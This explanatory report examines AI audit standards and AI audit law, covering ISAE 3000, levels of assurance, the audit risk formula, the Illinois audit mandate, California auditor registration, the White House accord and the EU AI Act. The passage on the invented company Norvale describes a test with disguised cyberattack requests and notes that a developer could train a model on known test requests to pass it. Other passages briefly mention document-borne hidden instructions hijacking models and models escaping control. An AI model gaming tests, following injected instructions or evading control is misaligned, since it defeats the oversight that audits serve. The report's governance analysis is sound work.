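# Audit Standards in AI Governance: What They Can Guarantee, and How They Compare with Finance, Aviation and Medical Devices

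## What an audit standard is and what an audit report asserts

In an audit, an independent party checks an organisation or a product against stated requirements and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. An audit standard is a set of agreed rules for this work: how independent the auditor must be, how much evidence is enough, what to document and how to word the report. Financial auditors have worked under such rules for decades, but AI developers are new to them. Illinois now requires outside audits by law, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Supporters of state audit laws expect the new auditors to work much as accounting firms do, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states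 laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this comparison explicitly. One difficulty, Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, is that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an AI developer has published a frontier AI framework, its own account of how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The framework commits the company to test every model before release for the ability to assist cyberattacks, and to give the results to a safety committee. At the end of the year, management states that the company did both for all eight releases. Business customers and an insurer want to rely on that statement but cannot see the records, so the company hires an audit firm.

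The firm first reads the framework and decides whether it is precise enough to judge the company's conduct against. The firm and the company sign a letter setting the terms of the work. The auditors then pick several of the eight releases, read the test logs, compare test dates with release dates, rerun a few tests and interview committee members. They ask management to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. Finally, the firm signs and dates a report giving its opinion that management's statement that the company followed its framework is fairly stated in all material respects. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who rely on the report.

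These steps and this wording follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard is for accountants who check something other than historical financial information, such as a sustainability report or a company's compliance with a law. Practitioners from other professions may also use it if they are bound by equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

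Every engagement of this kind has at least three parties: the auditee, the auditor and the report's users. The auditee remains responsible for the thing under audit and needs its own good grounds for its claims, even without an audit. The auditor is responsible only for the conclusion. Without outside users, the same work would be consulting, which serves only the client. The auditee often hires the auditor, as here, but the IAASB's rules also allow a legislature, the users or another third party to do so.

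### Criteria and audit standards

Public debate often uses the phrase "AI audit standards" for two different kinds of rules. In the example, the framework supplies the criteria, which are the requirements the auditor judges the company against. ISAE 3000 is the audit standard, which governs the auditor's own conduct. For instance, it requires the audit firm to be independent and to keep records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job follow what the firm did and why. When the firm uses outside specialists, as an AI audit will often require, it must judge their competence and objectivity, and it keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

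An audit is of little use if the framework demands almost nothing, however careful the auditor is, or if the auditor only asks management whether it complied. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to check, before accepting a job, that the criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague expectations do not qualify. Even precise criteria can lead to different conclusions. If one assessor measures customer satisfaction by the complaints a firm resolves and another by repeat purchases, the same firm could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

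If suitable criteria do not exist, the auditor may not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. Even then, the report may not cite ISAE 3000. A legislature can therefore order audits before anyone has settled the criteria, but the auditor could not present the resulting reports as meeting the profession's standard.

Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In the example, management makes a claim and the auditor checks it, which the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditors would run their own tests and report how the results compare with the criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an AI industry body, similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions are sound, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods.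 Confirmatory assessments are presumably cheaper to arrange, but an auditor who starts from the developer's tests can easily miss whatever those tests miss.

### Other kinds of check

Audits are one of several kinds of check, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out the vocabulary that two international standards bodies use for them. It distinguishes checks partly by who does them. In a first-party check, a provider examines its own product or organisation, as when a developer's safety team tests a model before release. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest, as when a hospital tries out a diagnostic model before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, like the audit firm in the example. If a developer hires outside specialists to attack its model and directs their work, the exercise is still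 first-party under ISO/IEC's definition because the developer controls the work.

Checkers also do different kinds of work. An evaluation tests what an AI system does or can do. METR, an independent research organisation, tests models for dangerous capabilities. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several outside evaluators that developers already use. A score on a set of hacking tasks is a fact about the model. It can support an audit only once a criterion sets which scores are acceptable or what the developer must do about them. In an inspection, the checker examines a particular thing and judges whether it meets requirements. For example, an engineer might inspect a data centre to see whether the locks and access controls around a model match a security specification.

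Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation conforms to a standard. AI developers typically publish their ISO security certificates on "trust centre" web pages. Accreditation is an authoritative body's statement that the certifier or auditor is itself competent and impartial. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so stands to gain from the answer.

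A conformity assessment is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements. The EU's AI Act requires one before a high-risk system, such as one that underwrites loans, goes on the market. The term covers self-assessment as well as assessment by an outside party, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the Act's assessment as external.

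### Internal and external audit

Internal auditors examine their organisation's governance, risk management and controls, and report to its board rather than to the managers whose work they review. An internal audit team at an AI developer might check whether staff can bypass the approval step before a release, or whether monitoring of an unreleased model produces alerts that someone reads. Gomez and colleagues let developers decide whether to set up such a team, but conclude that one designed for the purpose can play a central role in strengthening safety governance. As of December 2025, they had found little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks, as opposed to particular models and security controls.

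Internal auditors have unrestricted access to a company's information by design and can work all year, whereas an external auditor sees only what the contract or the law allows. But internal auditors report to the board, and an insurer or a customer has little reason to rely on a check that the company controls. Hiring an outside firm to do the internal audit does not make it a third-party check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want external auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. This would combine an internal auditor's access with an external auditor's independence. Under ISAE 3000, an external auditor may also use internal auditors' work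 after judging their objectivity, competence and methods.

### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

The engagement's level of assurance determines how sure the external auditor has to be. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and words the conclusion positively, stating that in its opinion the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, stating that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company did not comply. In the cyberattack example, reasonable assurance would require the auditor to establish how the company's release controls work and to do more than ask the staff in charge to confirm that the controls exist. A limited engagement might consist mostly of interviews and a look at summary figures.

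The IAASB assigns no percentage to either reasonable or limited assurance. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions may rest on very different amounts of work. The report must state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. It must also summarise what the auditor did, and readers need that summary to judge how much work supports the conclusion. Criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, and an auditor who cannot get the evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion may not switch to a limited one for that reason. Both rules could constrain AI audits, where criteria are new and auditors often have little access.

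At either level, the auditor can reach four kinds of conclusion. One is the unmodified conclusion, the IAASB's term for what is better known as an unqualified or clean opinion.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | In the cyberattack example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement | The auditors find no material exception to management's statement |
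| Qualified | Something material is wrong or impossible to verify, but the effect is confined | The statement holds except for one release, whose test logs are missing |
| Adverse | The misstatement is both material and pervasive | The company skipped the tests for most releases |
| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the auditor cannot conclude anything | The company withholds nearly all the test logs |

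A disclaimer means the auditor gives no opinion, so it is not a weak pass. If the auditor can foresee that the company's restrictions will lead to a disclaimer, the auditor should decline the audit unless the law requires one.

Even a clean opinion with reasonable assurance is no guarantee. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which governs audits of financial statements, defines reasonable assurance as "high, but not absolute". Auditors examine samples, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Management may withhold information. Colluding employees may forge documents, which auditors are not trained to authenticate, and auditors have no legal power of search. IFAC therefore holds that a material misstatement discovered later does not by itself prove that the auditor did a bad job.

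The opinion also covers less than it may seem to. A clean opinion on a company's accounts does not assure readers that the company will survive. Similarly, the opinion in the example concerns only whether the developer ran its tests and reviewed the results, and a model could go through that process and still be dangerous. The auditor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers believe an audit assures and what it actually does.

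### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple formula for the risk of error that remains. In the plain form that AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* sets out, it reads:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of a claim to such a misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures also miss it. Inherent and control risk exist with or without an audit, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can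 lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

Take an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5. Before the auditor arrives, the chance that a material misstatement has arisen and survived the company's controls is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, then:

detection risk ≤ 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The procedures may miss at most one surviving misstatement in eight. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, splits this detection risk into the risk that broad analytical checks miss an error and the risk that detailed tests of individual items miss it. If the auditor thinks the broad checks would miss half of such errors, the detailed tests may miss a quarter, since 0.5 × 0.25 is 0.125, or one in eight. The more favorably the auditor rates the company's controls and the broad checks, the less detailed testing the formula requires, and high enough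 ratings can imply that none is necessary.

The PCAOB cautions that the model does not include every factor that may matter. The model treats the risks as independent and assumes that the auditor's own mistakes, as distinct from an unlucky sample, are negligible. The independence assumption is the less plausible of the two, because a manager who overrides a control to hide a skipped test may also forge the log that the auditor later reads, and this concealment raises both control risk and detection risk.

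The inputs, 0.8 and 0.5, are also judgements. IFAC describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. If control risk was really 0.9, an auditor who did just enough work for a detection risk of 0.125 has run an audit risk of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.125, or 9%, and the wording of the opinion would be the same. Financial auditors can base their judgements on long experience of how accounts go wrong, but auditors of AI developers probably have much less experience to draw on.

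The chance that a given clean opinion is wrong can also differ from 5%. Suppose the auditor withholds a clean opinion whenever it finds a material misstatement, and never reports one that isn't there. With the original figures, 60 of 100 audits involve no material misstatement, 35 end in a modified opinion, and 5 miss a material misstatement. That makes 65 clean opinions, of which 5, or nearly 8%, are wrong.

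### What an opinion depends on

The formula rests on conditions that the insurer in the example cannot take for granted. The signed opinion depends on the criteria, the auditor's access and evidence, how the auditor is chosen, and the consequences of the opinion, and a failure in any of these can make it meaningless. If the framework commits the company only to "appropriate testing", the auditor can find almost nothing to fault. If the company decides which logs the auditor sees, even strict criteria go largely unchecked. An audit firm that hopes for next year's contract has a motive to interpret ambiguous logs leniently. And the company can ignore an adverse opinion if it delays no release, drives away no customers and reaches no regulator.

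## The laws and agreements that call for AI audits

Illinois was the first US state to require developers of the most capable AI models to hire an outside auditor. California has created ways to recognise AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Six companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The EU requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, though most providers may carry it out themselves.

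### The Illinois audit

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it before it passed, according to Zimmermann (2026), *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

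The resulting law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that train, or start to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a company must hire an independent third party every year to carry out the audit.

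The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the developer's main safety duties. The developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it at least once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one where a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without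 meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

The Act's audit clause refers only to "this Section", and the duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and file an annual disclosure statement are in other sections. Levi and colleagues, and Cooley, another law firm, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations generally. The auditor would still encounter incident handling, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but has no clear duty to check that the developer reported each one to the state on time. A separate clause on equivalent federal rules implies that the Illinois audit does cover incident reporting, so a court might read the auditor's duty more broadly.

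The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Act doesn't define this phrase or "material deviations", which the auditor must describe and explain, and it doesn't specify whether the audit should provide reasonable or limited assurance. The report must set out the auditor's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, and readers will have to use these to judge how much work supports the verdict. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

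Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI safety has no established equivalent. ISAE 3000 is the most obvious candidate, but an auditor could not cite it if the developer's framework were too vague to audit. The auditor would still have a legal duty to follow generally accepted standards.

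Under the Act, a third-party auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which does not need a licence or state approval under the Act.

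The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These limits are sensible for model weights or test results about weapons, but they are hard to reconcile with the detailed records that ISAE 3000 requires auditors to keep.

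Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The two state offices can ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain full reports sometimes, since they exempted unredacted copies in its possession from freedom of information requests, but the Act doesn't plainly say how the state would get them.

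The Illinois law also sets no deadline for completing the audit, since the 30 days start only when the auditor delivers the report. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who started work on 1 January 2028 would have no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. Developers do already publish frameworks under California's law. Even so, the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

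Only the Attorney General can sue. The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for Google or Meta it is trivial. A developer violates the law if it fails to have the audit done or fails to follow its own framework. An unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its framework.

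### Models below the compute threshold

Lawmakers used training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability because it is easy to state as a number and a developer knows it before release. It may already be a poor proxy. Anthropic is one of the companies that Illinois legislators most plainly had in mind, but its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

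Whether a company escapes the Illinois law and whether one of its models does are separate questions. The Act defines a frontier model by its own compute, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains at least one such model. For a company with enough revenue, the possibilities are these:

| What the company trains | Is the company covered? | Which models does the audit reach? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model above 10²⁶ and others below | Yes | Those above |
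| Only models below 10²⁶ | No | None |
| A model below 10²⁶ that later training takes above it | Yes, from that later training | The updated model |

In the first case, the company must publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the framework only has to cover its frontier models. A capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations needs no transparency report or published risk assessment. If the company chooses to apply its framework to all its models, a breach involving a smaller model could arguably count as a failure to comply with the framework, but the Act doesn't settle this.

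In the second case, none of the duties apply, not even the duty to report incidents. The Act only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

Anthropic probably belongs in the first case. McCandlish's statement covered most of the year's Claude models, not all of them. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and its auditor would have to look at those models, but several widely used Claude models would fall outside the audit.

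Illinois adds the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold even though neither stage does on its own. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure also includes training after the original run, so the two counts are roughly comparable. They could still diverge over a series of updates. Nesov thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue to train existing base models, and under the Illinois rule this additional compute accumulates until an update takes the model over the threshold.

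Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The definition covers compute used to train and modify the small model but doesn't mention compute used to train the large one, so that compute may go uncounted. A distilled model could therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and remain far below 10²⁶. A developer that trained both models would normally be covered anyway because of the large one, but another company that did the distilling might not be.

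A fixed threshold in a statute will also cover a shrinking share of dangerous models as training methods improve, unless someone revises it. Nesov illustrates this with rough numbers. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the methods that became available in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶. The Illinois law applies only above 10²⁶, so it would not cover the new model. Another threefold improvement would reduce the operations needed to about 3 × 10²⁵. These inputs are guesses about one company's models, but the downward trend is hard to dispute.

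Lowering the compute threshold would be a reasonable first fix. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would mostly add models from companies that can afford auditors. This answers the usual objection that a low threshold burdens small developers. Levi and colleagues report that New York's law uses the same compute figure as Illinois's current one but also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, which makes it easier for efficiently trained models to fall outside the law.

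A threshold based on capability would address the problem more directly, but it needs a measure that developers can't easily game. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving science problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki was proposing a test for who needs an audit, and using loss for that purpose would also require figures that developers rarely share.

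The Illinois agency must recommend any changes to the Act in an annual report, the first of which is due by 1 January 2029. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in force until the legislature changes it.

### California's auditor rules

California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Cooley notes that neither state's frontier AI law requires an independent audit. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for AI auditors that have shown the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria are due in January 2028. Another California measure, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out the audits it covers.

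Registration becomes compulsory for auditors, but it does not show that they are competent. Designation is meant to show customers that, but auditors can work without it. Neither measure requires AI developers to commission audits, so California will be regulating a service for which much of the demand comes from Illinois and private customers.

| Date | What happens in the United States |
|---|---|
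| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for signatories of the White House accord to hire external auditors |
| 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers must have disclosure statements on file in Illinois |
| January 2028 | Illinois framework and audit duties begin, and California's IVO criteria are due |
| January 2029 | California's bar on unregistered auditors begins, and the Illinois agency's first report is due |

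Developers must start hiring auditors for Illinois in the same month that California is due to publish its criteria for competent auditors, so few if any auditors will have a designation by then. California's ban on unregistered auditors takes effect a year later. During 2028, a developer can comply with the Illinois law by using an auditor that no public body has examined or listed. Many of these developers are based in California, so its register could eventually cover much of the market, but the first audit reports will probably set expectations before then.

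One argument for starting anyway is that regulators might write better criteria after seeing real audits. Another is that a competent profession is unlikely to form before anyone is paying for its work. These arguments would be stronger if Illinois treated the first year as a trial, but the first reports will carry the same signed certification as later ones, so readers will have little basis for trusting them less.

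### The White House accord and Congress

The companies' promise to the White House has the earliest deadline. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at a meeting with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* refers to both internal and external audits, so the internal monitoring layer may resemble the internal audit teams that Gomez and colleagues proposed.

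Unlike the Illinois law, the accord binds only the companies that sign it, so whether it covers Anthropic doesn't depend on a compute threshold. Companies that don't sign have no obligations under it, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories.

The term "independent audit" also defines a promise only loosely. A company could keep its word by commissioning a reasonable assurance opinion on its whole framework, or by paying for a two-week review of a single security control and showing the result only to management. The term doesn't specify the criteria, the level of assurance, the auditor's access or who will read the report. The December deadline is for hiring auditors, which is much easier than completing an audit. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a positive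 step towards self-regulation in many ways, but finds that it leaves questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

Enforcement is the other weakness. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). That would be a strange way to run an audit, since a competitor has an interest both in finding fault and in excusing practices it shares. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions a planned 10-person board to oversee AI safety, which might do better if it could set criteria and reject unsuitable auditors.

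State law may give the promise a little force in the meantime. The Illinois ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk applies as soon as the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer that falsely announced it had hired a safety auditor could therefore be in breach a year before Illinois requires it to have one, though it could openly abandon the accord without breaching the ban.

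At the time of the accord, no federal statute required these companies to undergo safety audits, and Duball took the agreement to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Bills in Congress had proposed other kinds of check. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have had a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develop voluntary guidelines for testing and assurance of AI systems. This would have helped to supply audit standards without requiring audits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make the government the evaluator by having the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI.

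Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Under the Illinois Act, the state's agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules, and a developer may then comply with the Act by meeting the federal standard. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent third-party audits. The voluntary accord would not seem to qualify, because it requires nothing. If Congress or a federal agency turned it into a binding rule that required such audits, developers could face one audit instead of two, and failing to meet the federal standard would also violate the Illinois Act.

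### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many more systems than the American laws do, but it requires outside checks less often than press accounts tend to suggest. Its high-risk systems fall into two groups. One is AI in products that already need third-party assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices. The other is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

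For the product group, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the existing product law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. It often involves a notified body, a certifier that an EU state has designated to assess products under EU law. For nearly all the listed uses, Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes internal control, in which the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outside party examines the system before it goes on sale. Loan underwriting falls under internal control, so the provider assesses its own system, although Fortune gave a loan-underwriting system as an example of external assessment.

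Biometrics is the exception. A provider of a high-risk biometric system may choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has recognised as a way to meet the law) or official common specifications. Otherwise, including when neither exists, it must go to a notified body. Delays in writing the standards therefore make outside assessment more likely for biometrics, while providers of hiring or credit systems still assess themselves, with less guidance on how to do it.

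When companies assess themselves under the Act, a false declaration is unlawful and market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation. But self-assessment is a first-party check, so it gives a bank's customers none of the independent assurance that the word "audit" implies. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays these duties. They start no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, compared with August 2026 and August 2027 in the original Act.

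The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one, so a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to fall under the EU's strictest model rules, but an Illinois audit would not cover it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it can respond to more efficient training in a way that Illinois cannot.

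Providers can show compliance by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, with two main exceptions. A signatory may skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip the test if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any, though it must then account for the added uncertainty. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage reduces scrutiny without delaying a release.

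These external tests are evaluations, like METR's work, because the outsiders examine what a model can do. They don't assess whether the company followed its framework over the year, which is the question in Illinois. The results go into a report for the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary. Meta, which later joined the White House accord, refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's underlying duties still bind both companies, and general-purpose model providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

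According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing for high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. The EU already requires independent audits of very large online platforms under its Digital Services Act, so its lighter treatment of AI providers does not reflect a general reluctance to use outside auditors.

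## What AI developers are audited against

In Illinois, auditors mainly assess a developer against a framework that the developer wrote, and the White House accord includes no audit criteria. Auditors could also use a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, or a performance requirement, which puts a measurable limit on what the AI system does. Management-system standards and most framework commitments concern process, so a company can meet them even if its model behaves badly.

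### One developer, three audits

Norvale, an invented company, is about to release a coding model. It has a written AI policy, a named person in charge of each risk, and a risk register that lists misuse for cyberattacks and the planned response. Managers review the register every quarter. A certifier reads the records, interviews staff and issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Norvale's frontier AI framework commits the company to testing every model for misuse before release, showing the results to a safety committee and applying "appropriate" safeguards. The company sends the model 10,000 disguised requests for help breaking into computer systems, and the model gives usable help with 42. The committee reads the results, decides the existing safeguards are appropriate and approves the release. An auditor finds records of every step and reports that Norvale followed its framework.

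A bank that wants to buy the model requires that it give usable help with at most 0.1% of requests on this same test. Norvale's rate is 0.42%, so it fails. Nobody made a mistake in the two earlier audits, and all three auditors could agree on every fact.

| Criteria | What a pass means | Norvale's result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working process for finding and treating AI risks | Pass |
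| The developer's own framework | The company kept its promises, whether they were strict or weak | Pass |
| At most 0.1% usable help | This version of the model stayed within the limit on this test | Fail, at 0.42% |

A numerical criterion is precise only if the details around it are too. Suppose an attacker may rephrase each request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 0.42% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9958¹⁰, or about 4.1%. The bank therefore has to specify how many attempts the test allows, which requests it includes and what counts as usable help. It should also keep the requests secret, because a developer that has seen them can train the model to refuse those specifically. Brundage and colleagues want protection against this kind of gaming, and want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the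 company's.

Meeting performance criteria is also weak evidence about the next model, because a company with no process for managing risk could pass once by luck. Process criteria are a better guide to whether the company will catch problems in later releases. Buyers have good reason to want both kinds of criteria.

Aviation has numerical safety targets, but none of the AI laws described above sets one for frontier models. Some published criteria do at least cover the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, as a detailed questionnaire that guides assessors step by step through a system's technical characteristics and operation. The assessors use the evidence to argue that the system is trustworthy, but two assessors could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

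### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. Its clauses follow the same template as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, and cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The organisation must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, the system's impact on them. An annex lists controls for areas such as data, transparency and supplier relationships. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out.

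Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, and the standard leaves context, contract or law to define which risks are unacceptable. Norvale can therefore accept a 0.42% rate and remain certified, provided it assessed the risk and recorded its decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and that ISO/IEC 42006:2025, the certifiers' own standard, says the same. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, likewise treats conformity with the standard and the machine's security as separate findings.

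It is too early to tell whether certified companies have fewer incidents. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes even the evidence on adoption as thin.

The other document that companies often cite is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and a companion profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. The framework groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary guidance, and companies cannot be certified against it directly. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) credits NIST with the technical indicators needed to quantify a model's robustness and security. That seems generous, because the framework helps a company decide what to measure, such as how easily hidden instructions in a document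 can hijack a model, but does not set a tolerable level of risk. An auditor would have to get the pass mark from another source.

### AIUC-1

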